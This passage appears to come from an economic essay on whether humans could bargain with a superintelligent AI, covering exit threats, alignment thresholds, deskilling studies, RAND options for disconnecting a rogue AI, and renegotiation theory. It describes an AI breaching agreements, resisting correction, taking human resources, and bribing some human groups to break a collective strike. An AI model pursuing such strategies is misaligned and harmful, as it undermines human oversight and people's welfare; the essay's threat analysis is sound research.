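The share that keeps humans productive must also be smaller than 1 − θ, or the AI would be no better off with their help than without it.

Suppose that humans in the running example had 60 points before there was any AI. They would then need 30 percent of the 200 points to be as well off as before, and exit would leave them with 30 points, half of what they once had. At an independence of 0.45, the AI would accept any deal that gave humans less than 110. Any deal that gave them between 60 and 110 would therefore leave humans better off than before AI, and the AI better off than if humans exited. Such deals exist only when independence is below 0.7. At 0.75, the AI would give humans at most 50. Humans would still take that rather than exit with 30, but they would be poorer than before AI existed.

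This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. If the AI became ten times as productive, it would produce ten times as much with human help and ten times as much without it, so the same share of its output would depend on humans. A much more capable AI might therefore need people as much as before if it still couldn't repair an electrical transformer. Mohseni assumes that in practice AI will become less dependent on humans as it becomes more capable, which is plausible but does not follow from the model.

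Humans can raise the limit if they can damage what the AI has. Let γ (gamma) be the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. The most the AI will give is then 1 − θ + γ. At an independence of 0.75, the power to destroy 20 of the AI's 200 points raises this maximum from 50 points to 70, which is again above the 60 that humans need. But the AI would be giving more to avoid damage, and it would do better if there were no humans. Capability does matter here, because γ shrinks unless humans' power to do damage grows with the AI's output. If that output grew to 2,000 points and humans could still destroy only 20, γ would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. The AI would then give at most 26 percent of the total, less than the required 30.

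Humans may not get a deal that benefits them even when one is possible. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's bargaining solution with a weight for bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. Across thousands of randomly chosen settings, a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that did not care about humans was possible in 62 percent, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the gap. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

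An AI with all the bargaining power gives humans the larger of their exit payoff and the amount they need to keep working. Suppose that food, housing, training and equipment for the human workforce take 40 points. Humans would accept 30 rather than leave, but the AI gives them 40 because workers who got less could not keep its factories running. If humans could get 50 on their own, the AI would have to give them 50. The earlier prediction that an AI which makes all the offers pushes humans down to 30 therefore holds only if people can do their work on 30. In each of these cases, humans end up with less than the 60 they had before AI, even though the AI needs them.

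### Would a superintelligence still want to trade?

Some economists and lawyers hope that human work will keep its value however capable AI becomes. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. For the same reason, an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them to look after its servers, if the computing power needed to control a robot were worth more elsewhere. Such trade could even become more valuable as the AI grows more capable.

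An AI that is short of a resource has reason to hire people only if they don't need that resource to survive. People can live without advanced AI chips, so an AI short of chips has reason to hire them. But they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have strong reason to take the power supply and let humans starve.

Mohseni replies that this kind of trade proves only that humans add something, so that independence is below one. If they add 10 percent to what the AI can produce, it would give them at most 20 of the 200 points, and they would get more by leaving. The trade can sustain humans only if what they add is worth more than what they need, which is a much stronger condition than being worth hiring for an hour.

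Salib and Goldstein similarly limit their own argument. They set aside "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and may need nothing from it. They do not assume that every superintelligence is high-power, since one short of chips might still gain from trade. But they say that neither gains from trade nor losses from conflict would give the most capable AIs a reason to cooperate.

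### An AI that needs nothing from humans

When the AI is fully independent, its exit payoff in the running example is 200. It loses nothing by exiting, and unless it cares about humans, any resources it leaves them are a loss. Mohseni represents how much the AI cares with a number between 0 and 1, called its alignment, α (alpha). The AI maximizes an average of its own output, with weight 1 − α, and the human payoff, with weight α.

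Suppose that the AI has all the bargaining power and is deciding whether to give humans a little more. This costs it κ units of output per unit of resources, which count for (1 − α)κ. It raises the human payoff at some rate u′, which counts for αu′. The AI continues to give as long as the second amount is larger. For humans to reach their old standard of living, it must still be willing to give when their share is x_h. The alignment at which this happens is

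α = κ / (κ + u′(x_h)).

If resources are three times as productive in human hands as they were before AI, a third of them restores the old standard of living. Mohseni's formula for the human payoff is then 1 − e^(−3x), where x is the human share of resources. At a share of one third, the payoff rises at a rate of 3/e, or about 1.1. If the AI's capability is 100, the required alignment is 100/101.1, or about 0.99, which means the AI would have to give human welfare about 91 times the weight it gives its own goal. At a capability of 1, the required alignment is 0.48. Better bargaining by humans would hardly help, because at a capability of 100 no division of bargaining power brings the required alignment below 0.98.

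These numbers depend on how we measure the two payoffs, so only the trend is informative. The trend toward perfect alignment depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which means that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to humans. If resources also became 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a hundredth of them, and the required alignment would be 0.73 instead of 0.99. In Mohseni's simulations of settings where humans are weakest, the typical requirement falls from 0.98 to 0.51 if the value of the AI's goal does not grow with its capability.

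Barnett's reply, in a 2024 essay that Mohseni cites, is strongest here. An AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and people mainly want a comfortable life, it can satisfy them using few resources. Mohseni agrees, but adds that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI with its own goal has a reason to resist correction, and it resists more when correction works better, so it would need some care for humans even if its goals were modest. Mohseni also grants that an AI that can get what it wants without touching anything humans have would leave them no worse off than before it existed. This requires that the AI not want their land, energy and materials badly enough to outbid them, but it doesn't require the AI to be hostile or kind.

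Whether Barnett is right matters very little for the threat to exit, though it matters a great deal for how people would live. If a fully independent AI wants what humans have, refusing to work for it won't stop it from taking those things. If it doesn't, humans may be able to leave safely, but their leaving gives the AI no reason to share more with them.

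## What would humans lose by leaving?

The human exit payoff of 30 is invented, like the AI's 90, but it matters more to humans because it sets their minimum share. Suppose again that humans had 60 points before AI existed. If they could immediately return to that way of life, they would lose 40 of the 100 points they get from the bargain by leaving. Those 40 points are the value of the AI's services, such as designing new medicines.

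Humans would probably end up below 60, though. After years of relying on the AI, they may have forgotten how to do its work, and they may have scrapped the equipment and closed the organizations that used to do it. Disconnecting from the AI could also cause damage, for instance if hospitals and power plants run on the same networks as the AI. People can relearn skills and repair damage, but they go without the AI's services for as long as they stay out of the bargain.

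### Losing the services

In June 2026, customers of the AI company Anthropic lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by early the next morning, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Access came back on July 1, as Schenck reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

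Most users probably lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. It had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone had had time to rebuild their work around it. Users could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect, or switch to GPT-5.5, from its rival OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark, so users did lose the difference between the best model and the next best. If Fable 5 was worth 100 points to someone, GPT-5.5 was worth 95, and having no AI at all was worth 60, that person lost 5 points, compared with the 40 they would have lost if every model had been withdrawn.

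In a full withdrawal, people would also be hurt when others they depend on lost AI. A firm that lost Fable 5 in June could still rely on suppliers, banks and customers that used other models. If everybody lost AI at once, the firm would have to cope with disruption to those businesses as well as its own.

It is harder to say how much people would lose without any AI, because usage figures don't measure that loss. According to METR (2026), for example, about 4 percent of code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, come from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. How much people would lose without the tool depends on whether they could have written those changes by hand, and how much longer that would have taken.

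### Unwilling or unable?

METR has tried to measure the difference directly. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), so giving up AI would have saved them time. METR began a second experiment that August, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The programmers proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

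This time AI seemed to help. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with it, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. If these estimates are right, the same work would take the first group about 22 percent longer without AI and the second group 4 percent longer. But both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves.

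The main reason is that many programmers did not want to work without AI. A growing share refused to join a study that required them to do half their work that way, although METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The study therefore left out many of the people and tasks that losing AI would have set back most.

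Pay may explain some of the refusals. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, and people might put up with an inconvenience for the higher rate but not for the lower one. METR thinks programmers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it changed the pay and the AI tools at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

These programmers were mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to work without AI. They had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned their trade before AI could do much of it. One compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which people can still do even if they would rather not.

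Humans' unwillingness to leave is enough to undermine their threat to exit, even if they would manage well without the AI. If the AI expects them to find life without it too tedious, it can breach the bargain. But people can overcome unwillingness when enough is at stake. METR's programmers turned down $50 an hour, and the same people might put up with a lot of tedium to stop an AI from taking most of what they had. Determination would help much less if they no longer knew how to do the work.

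### Losing the skills

Some of the most direct evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The doctors then worked with the tool on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

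Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Nobody assigned doctors at random to use the tool, so something else that changed over those months may explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for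 age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

Two other results in the same study are also reasons for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the tool arrived. Doctors may have become less attentive even when the tool was on, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies this study as the only direct evidence of deskilling its search found, and treats the result as an early signal.

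*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to an exit, because the researchers took the AI away after doctors had used it. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimeters across.

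| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the decline is closer to a habit of relying on help than to a lost ability. This trial has weaknesses too, since some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. They had also practiced for well over a year by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial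 on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

These studies suggest that experienced people who lose an AI assistant can do their old job about as well as before, perhaps after a short adjustment. That would make a threat to exit more believable, but the finding applies to tools that help with one part of a job. The Polish and Norwegian doctors still steered the instrument, studied the screen and removed growths themselves, so they never stopped practicing. If a superintelligence did the whole examination for thirty years, the doctors who knew how would retire, nobody would train to replace them, and the skill would disappear even if no individual doctor got worse at it.

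### Damage from disconnecting

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled access to the model, and its other models kept running. An AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would be much harder to disconnect. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, considers three methods that the United States might use on short notice and without other countries' help: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. These are extreme measures, meant for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Some go beyond exit, since they attack the AI as well as withholding things from it. But if an AI refuses to give up the computers it runs on, people may have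 no gentler way to withhold them.

The internet has no off switch, but people could try to disable the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organizations run its 13 central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, when the copies of their records stored elsewhere expired. People would be largely cut off, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. This method could therefore harm humans more than the AI.

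A second approach is to persuade or force the largest network operators to stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and the AI might find other routes. Cutting the physical connections would be more reliable, but there are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but that a complete physical shutdown is impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to hunt it down without the internet, and they would lose much of what they use to run factories, payments, emergency services and traffic control.

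A nuclear explosion high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse, and those that house large computing facilities may weaken it a lot. The power grid is more exposed. An attack of this kind might therefore spare many of the AI's computers and leave people without electricity, though the AI would also need power. Other nuclear states could mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

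Vermeer argues that a pulse would make sense only if it set the AI back more than it set back humanity's ability to respond. Comparing the two sides' losses this way is sensible in an open fight, where what each side has left affects who wins, but it is a poor guide to whether a threat is credible.

Programs designed to fight the AI would do the least damage to human infrastructure. Some would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers them somewhat more promising than the other methods but highly speculative. A tightly controlled program might be too weak to beat a rogue AI, and one that was free enough to win might itself get out of control.

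All of this is one researcher's preliminary analysis, and nobody has tried any of these methods on a worldwide scale. Officials and experts might also disagree about when to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed an AI, China or terrorists. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the exercise.

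Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, but expects them to do less damage when people know where the AI is running. Humans could therefore lose almost nothing by disconnecting an AI, as with Fable 5, or more than they would lose from all the other effects of exit combined. The loss depends mostly on how far the AI has spread and who controls the machines, and partly on whether people have prepared backups.

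### The first year and the years after

A single exit payoff of 30 doesn't show how much these losses change over time. The table below shows one way to arrive at that figure. It also includes the resources that Mohseni warns humans might lose to the AI after exit.

| Points | First year after exit | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Kept bargain | 100 | 100 |
| The AI's services | −40 | −40 |
| Resources lost to the AI | −15 | −15 |
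| Lost skills and equipment | −30 | 0 |
| Damage from disconnecting | −12 | 0 |
| What humans have left | 3 | 45 |

Suppose that each year humans close a fifth of the gap between what they have and the 45 points they can eventually reach. They get 3 points in the first year, about 11 in the second and 18 in the third. At a discount factor of 0.9, this path is worth as much as a steady 30 a year. At 0.99 it is worth 43, and at 0.5 only 10. More patient humans therefore have a higher floor under their share, because they give more weight to the years after they have recovered. They would still tolerate the original breach, which leaves them 80, because even a complete recovery gets them only 45.

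The speed of recovery also matters. If humans closed only a twentieth of the gap each year, leaving would be worth the same to them as a constant 16 a year at a discount factor of 0.9, and the AI could reduce their payoff almost to that level before they preferred to leave. Later recovery doesn't help if the first year is so bad that many people die.

We can't tell from today's evidence which of these numbers is realistic for a superintelligence. METR's programmers and the doctors in Poland and Norway returned to tasks that people already knew how to do. A superintelligence might also run things that no human had ever understood, such as a power grid it had redesigned from scratch. People would have no old skill to fall back on, and they might have to build a simpler grid before they could recover. They might also depend on the AI in ways that nobody notices until it is gone, and a three-week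 loss of one company's newest models is too small a test to reveal this.

A short exit is especially unattractive because humans would lose the most in the first year, when the AI would lose little. If humans left for a single year to bring the AI back to the original terms, they would get 3 points that year instead of the 80 they would have under the breach. Regaining 20 points in every later year would make up for this loss of 77 only if their discount factor were at least 0.79, compared with 0.71 if they got 30 points in the first year. If the AI's chips fail at a rate of a fifth a year and it can't replace them, it still gets 90 points in the first year, but only about 12 in the tenth. By then humans would have recovered to about 39.

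## Would humans be bargained out of carrying out the threat?

Suppose humans stop cooperating after the AI breaks the bargain, and they intend never to resume. Humans now get 30 points a year and the AI gets 90. Each would get 100 if they cooperated again, so the AI can propose that they do. If humans agree, the breach has lowered the AI's payoff to 90 for only a short time. An AI that expected humans to agree would therefore have had little reason to keep the bargain.

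*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) raised this problem for agreements that no outside authority enforces. Subgame perfection rules out punishments that one party would want to abandon alone, but it allows punishments that both parties would want to abandon together. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1. The players could threaten never to cooperate again after anyone cheats. That threat is subgame perfect, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. But the victim might propose to overlook the matter "just this once", as Farrell and Maskin (1989) put it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, and both would then get 2 instead of 0.

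Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives an example with two rounds. In the first round the players can get 4 each, though either could get 5 by cheating. In the second round there are two stable outcomes that matter, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 1. If the players plan to play the 3 outcome after good behavior and the 1 outcome after cheating, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so a patient player doesn't cheat. But if they can talk again between the rounds, they will never settle for 1 when both could have 3. A cheat then loses nothing later, so the players can't get 4 each in the first round.

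### Punishments that both sides would drop

A plan for a repeated game specifies what the parties will do after every possible history, including those in which someone cheated. Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and none of the futures it specifies is better for both parties than another. The reasoning is that if both parties believe they could have a future worth 100 to each of them, they won't accept one worth 30 to one and 90 to the other merely because someone cheated last year.

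Permanent exit fails this test, since 30 and 90 are both below 100. It fails even if a breach leaves humans with only 25 and they really would leave. After they left, the AI could offer them 31 and keep 169, and they would be better off accepting. The option to leave still guarantees humans 30 points, but it no longer restores the original terms, because the AI can expect to negotiate new ones.

Some punishments do pass. Let v_H and v_A be what the bargain gives humans and the AI in an average period. To punish the AI, there must be a pair of actions a, one for each party, such that

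c_A(a) < v_A and g_H(a) ≥ v_H.

Here g_H(a) is what humans get in a period when both parties carry out the punishment, and c_A(a) is the most the AI could get in that period, whether or not it goes along, while humans do their part. The first condition ensures that the AI gets less during the punishment than it would from the bargain. The second removes the humans' reason to call off the punishment, because they get at least as much while punishing as they would from the bargain. A second pair of actions has to meet the same conditions with the roles reversed, in case humans are the ones who cheat. Farrell and Maskin proved that if both pairs exist, the bargain can survive renegotiation when the parties are patient enough. Conversely, any bargain that survives must meet these conditions, or in some borderline cases a version with ≤ in place of <.

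The prisoner's dilemma easily meets these conditions. As punishment, the cheater has to cooperate for a time while the victim cheats, so the victim gets 3 instead of 2 and the cheater can get no more than 0. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that renegotiation rules out nothing in this game when the players are patient, because the punishing player can always profit from the punishment.

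### Making the AI pay

Humans gain nothing by refusing to work for the AI, so withdrawal alone is the wrong kind of punishment. It can work if the AI has to compensate them to end it. Suppose that after a breach, humans withdraw until the AI gives them 70 points' worth of medicines, computing power or anything else they value.

| In a given year | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept bargain | 100 | 100 |
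| Humans withdraw, the AI refuses to pay | 30 | 90 |
| Humans withdraw, the AI pays 70 | 100 | 20 |

Humans get 100 in the year of payment, as much as they would by forgiving the AI. If they asked for 71, they would strictly prefer payment to forgiveness. While humans stay away, the AI can get at most 90, by refusing, which is less than 100, so both conditions hold. The AI could also punish a human breach by taking its extra 20 points for a time. It would then get 120, and humans could get at most 80.

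The AI must also prefer paying now to refusing for one more year. If it pays now, it gets 20 this year instead of 90, a loss of 70. Next year it gets 100 instead of the 20 it would get if it delayed paying until then, a gain of 80. It pays now if 80 times its discount factor is at least 70, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.875. A superintelligence might well be that patient, and here its patience helps humans.

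The AI would lose 80 points by making one payment, which is far more than the 20 it gained from this breach but less than the 100 it would gain by taking all 200 points for a year. Farrell and Maskin's general method is to repeat the punishment for several periods. With two years of payments, the AI would lose 80 points twice, and it would still rather pay than refuse if its discount factor were at least about 0.94.

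The scheme gets harder to sustain as the AI becomes less dependent on humans. With an exit payoff of E, the AI pays only if its discount factor is at least 70/(170 − E). That minimum is 0.7 when E is 70, 0.93 when E is 95 and nearly 0.99 when E is 99. When E is 100, no discount factor below 1 is enough, and no other punishment would work either, because humans could not hold the AI below its agreed 100. If they withdrew, it would get at least 100 by ignoring their demands, and if they kept working, it could get 120 by breaching again. The first condition therefore fails. This limit on E matches the limit of 50 percent on independence.

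The less humans would get from leaving, the larger their demand would be. If leaving gave them only 3 points in the first year, the AI would have to give them 97 to bring them up to 100, but it would have only 90 that year. It would need savings to draw on and a discount factor of about 0.91. Humans should also not lower their demand as they recovered, since that would reward the AI for waiting.

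In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof and fixed it by requiring slightly stronger conditions. The reparations scheme doesn't depend on that step, because we can check each party's choices directly, as above.

### Would a better offer tempt both sides?

Weak renegotiation-proofness only compares the futures within one plan, so both parties might still prefer a different plan. While humans are withdrawn and the AI gives them points, the two sides share only 120 points instead of 200. At a discount factor of 0.9, a year of this followed by the old bargain is worth as much as a steady 100 points to humans and 92 to the AI. Both would gain from immediately starting a new bargain that gave humans 101 and the AI 99, and humans could defend that bargain by demanding 71 points.

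Humans can avoid this temptation by demanding more. At 0.9 the AI would pay as much as 90, and humans who expected that would turn down 101/99. Farrell and Maskin call a plan strongly renegotiation-proof if, at every stage, no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan is better for both parties. Some games have no such plan, but Baliga and Evans (2000) prove in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* that one always exists if two patient parties can make large enough payments to each other. In the plan they construct, the cheater pays a fine and also endures a period of unfavorable play.

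These results don't favor humans in particular. Baliga and Evans find that, if the parties are patient, any division can last as long as it wastes nothing and gives each party more than it could secure alone. So 100/100 could survive, and so could 31/169. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, had already shown that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof. With a single year of reparations, the largest share that humans could defend in the running example is 30 + 80δ, where δ is the AI's discount factor. That is 70 for an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 and 102 for one with 0.9.

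The reparations scheme also depends on when the parties can talk. Suppose the AI announces in January that it won't pay. Humans now face a year on 30 points, and the AI can again suggest that everyone go back to work. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) describes how earlier models differ on this. In Levin's model, the parties can renegotiate only before a payment is due. The cheater pays a fine and cooperation resumes immediately. Because this punishment wastes nothing, the parties have nothing to gain by renegotiating it. In the running example, a fine of 30 with humans back at work the same day would deter the breach at any discount factor of at least 2/3. Fong and Surti's model also allows talks between the payment date and the moment the parties act. If the AI hasn't paid by then, both sides would again like to call off the strike.

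In Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, the parties negotiate at the start of every period. If they agree, they split what the agreement adds, and if they don't, they may play in a way that is bad for both. If humans and the AI negotiated this way after a breach, with exit if they failed to agree, an even split of the gains would again be Nash's 70/130, which gives the AI more than it had before the breach. For humans to get back to 100, the AI has to believe that a dispute will end in reparations. It pays them because it expects humans to hold out until it does, which they do because they expect it to pay. I think this is the most fragile part of the scheme, since the AI would have good reason to weaken humans' expectation that it will pay.

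### Should a breach change what people accept?

Farrell and Maskin's argument treats a breach as irrelevant once it has happened. One can object that people who have seen the AI break its word may reasonably refuse terms they would once have accepted. Farrell and Maskin partly agree, because if the past never affected what people did, no threat could work, since every punishment is a response to something past. In their middle position, a breach can decide which of several futures the parties choose, but it can't make them choose one that is worse for both than another.

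A breach is also evidence about what the AI will do next. If humans conclude that it will cheat again, forgiving it is worth less than 100 a year to them. But distrust alone does little to make the threat to exit believable, because humans would be better off staying even if the AI were certain to commit the same breach every year. They would refuse to come back only if they feared something much worse. Suppose they thought that a forgiven AI would either keep the bargain or take everything they had. They would stay away if they put the chance of losing everything above 70 percent.

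People may also refuse to reopen an agreement on principle. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found that many subjects in a laboratory trust game did not renegotiate even when it had no strategic downside. Most made promises and largely kept them, including costly ones. Being able to renegotiate made subjects more trustworthy, and renegotiating successfully made them even more so. Talks after a breach may therefore do less damage among people than the theory predicts. Neither finding is much evidence about a superintelligence, which might not share such norms but could learn to exploit them.

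Other economists have built resistance to forgiveness into the rules. Farrell and Maskin describe work by DeMarzo and by Asheim in which either party can insist at any time on going back to the original plan. In Asheim's version, if the parties agree to skip a punishment, one of them can cheat during the truce and then demand a return to the plan. The cheater would go unpunished, because both parties had departed from the plan and it doesn't punish departures by both at once. A party that foresees this won't agree to the truce.

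Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, go further and let a norm penalize whoever proposes to change it. In their example, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, are stuck in a bad relationship worth 0.5 to each. Ann could suggest a better one worth 1 to each. But if refusing would give Bob 2 and Ann 0, he will refuse, so Ann will keep quiet. A relationship that is bad for both can therefore last even though they can talk freely and know everything relevant. Payments make the bad relationship easier to sustain, because a fine on the proposer can go to the person who refused.

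Humans could apply this to an AI that asks for forgiveness by adding 10 points to the bill each time it asks. Refusing would then leave humans with 110 in the year of payment, compared with 100 if they forgave. Stopping humans from proposing peace is harder. People living on 30 points would ask for it if the only penalty were going back to work for 80, so the penalty would have to keep them at about 30 and give the AI up to 170 for refusing. Safronov and Strulovici's results imply that exit is at the very edge of what such a norm could sustain when the parties can exchange points one for one. A norm that punishes proposals could just as easily punish humans for asking for a fairer bargain.

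Safronov and Strulovici assume nearly the opposite in a later model, described in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025). The parties agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to talk, and they talk as often as they can without destroying cooperation. Punishments are therefore only just long enough to deter cheating. In the games the model covers, each party's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by cheating. If the dispute with the AI were such a game, the side with more to gain by cheating would get the larger payoff, and that side is unlikely to be humans. But the model covers only two-party games where cooperation requires a punishment that wastes something. It would be relevant if the AI could not pay reparations, or if humans had no way to receive them.

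### Separate deals

The analysis so far has treated humanity as one party. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were right for three or more players, because some of the players could make a deal without the rest. Baliga and Evans kept to two players for the same reason. An AI facing a strike needs to persuade only enough people to keep its power plants and factories running.

Mohseni shows that competition between human groups can eliminate humanity's gains from bargaining. Say two groups could each supply all the chips the AI needs, and each has an exit payoff of 15 points, which is what it would get if it dealt with nobody. If the first group asks for 50, the second can win the deal by asking for 49. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 15, where neither gains by going lower. Humanity then gets a total of 30, the same as if neither group had made a deal,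 even if the AI could produce nothing without chips. If the groups have different exit payoffs, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of them. With exit payoffs of 10, 15 and 20, for example, the first group would win and get no more than 15.

Competition among AIs has the opposite effect. Mohseni considers several AIs that bid for human cooperation when humans can work with only one of them. The AIs raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal. Humans then get the most that a single AI would have agreed to give, which is 110 points at an independence of 45 percent but only 20 at 90 percent. Copies of the same model, or models run by the same company, might not bid against each other.

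The groups in Mohseni's example could protect themselves by selling chips only as a coalition. That would make chips a chokepoint, an input the AI can get from only one supplier or one united group. Each member would then have to turn down whatever the AI offered it to leave.

### Who would take a side payment?

In a simple example, humanity is divided into ten equal groups, and each gets 10 points a year under the bargain, 8 under the breach and 3 after exit. If all ten strike and the AI pays reparations, each gets 10 for that year. If the strike collapses, a group that held out gets 3 for the year. The AI privately offers to restore one group's 8 points if it returns to work. If the group considers only this year and assumes its own choice won't decide whether the strike succeeds, it should hold out only if it is at least 71 percent sure that the others will. If the AI offers 9, it needs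 to be 86 percent sure. If the AI offers 11, the group does better by accepting even when it is certain that the strike will succeed.

The AI could not offer 11 points to everyone, but it may not need everyone. If any three groups could keep it running, it could give each of them 11, which is 3 more than they get under the breach. The AI would give up 9 points in total, compared with 70 for reparations. It might even be able to offer less than 11, because the ten groups would be competing for three places and could undercut one another as the chip suppliers did. If the AI needed all ten groups, bribing nine would not be enough.

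The first people to accept a deal would probably be those who would suffer most from ending cooperation, such as patients who would die without the AI's medicines. Asking them to hold out for better terms on computing power would be hard to justify. Governments that distrust each other might also settle early, because a country that expects its rival to make a separate deal has a reason to make one first, even if both would rather continue the strike together. People who doubt that the strike will last also have little reason to suffer for it, so their doubt can cause it to fail.

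Nobody can undercut a small group that controls a chokepoint, however, so the AI has to pay it well. Mohseni computes a case in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is more than 92 percent independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal much earlier. On Mohseni's scale from 0 to 1, they need an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90 percent independent.

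Those figures depend more on two assumptions than on the chokepoint itself. Mohseni gives the rest of the population less than half the small group's bargaining power, and assumes that they would lose 80 percent of what they had before AI in a breakdown, while the small group would lose 20 percent. If the rest of the population had the same bargaining power and percentage loss as the small group, they would need no alignment at an independence of one half. The earlier result gives some support to the assumption about bargaining power, since ordinary workers can replace one another but the owners of a chokepoint can't be replaced. The assumption about losses is harder to judge, because a group that lives off selling chips to the AI might lose a great deal if the sales stopped.

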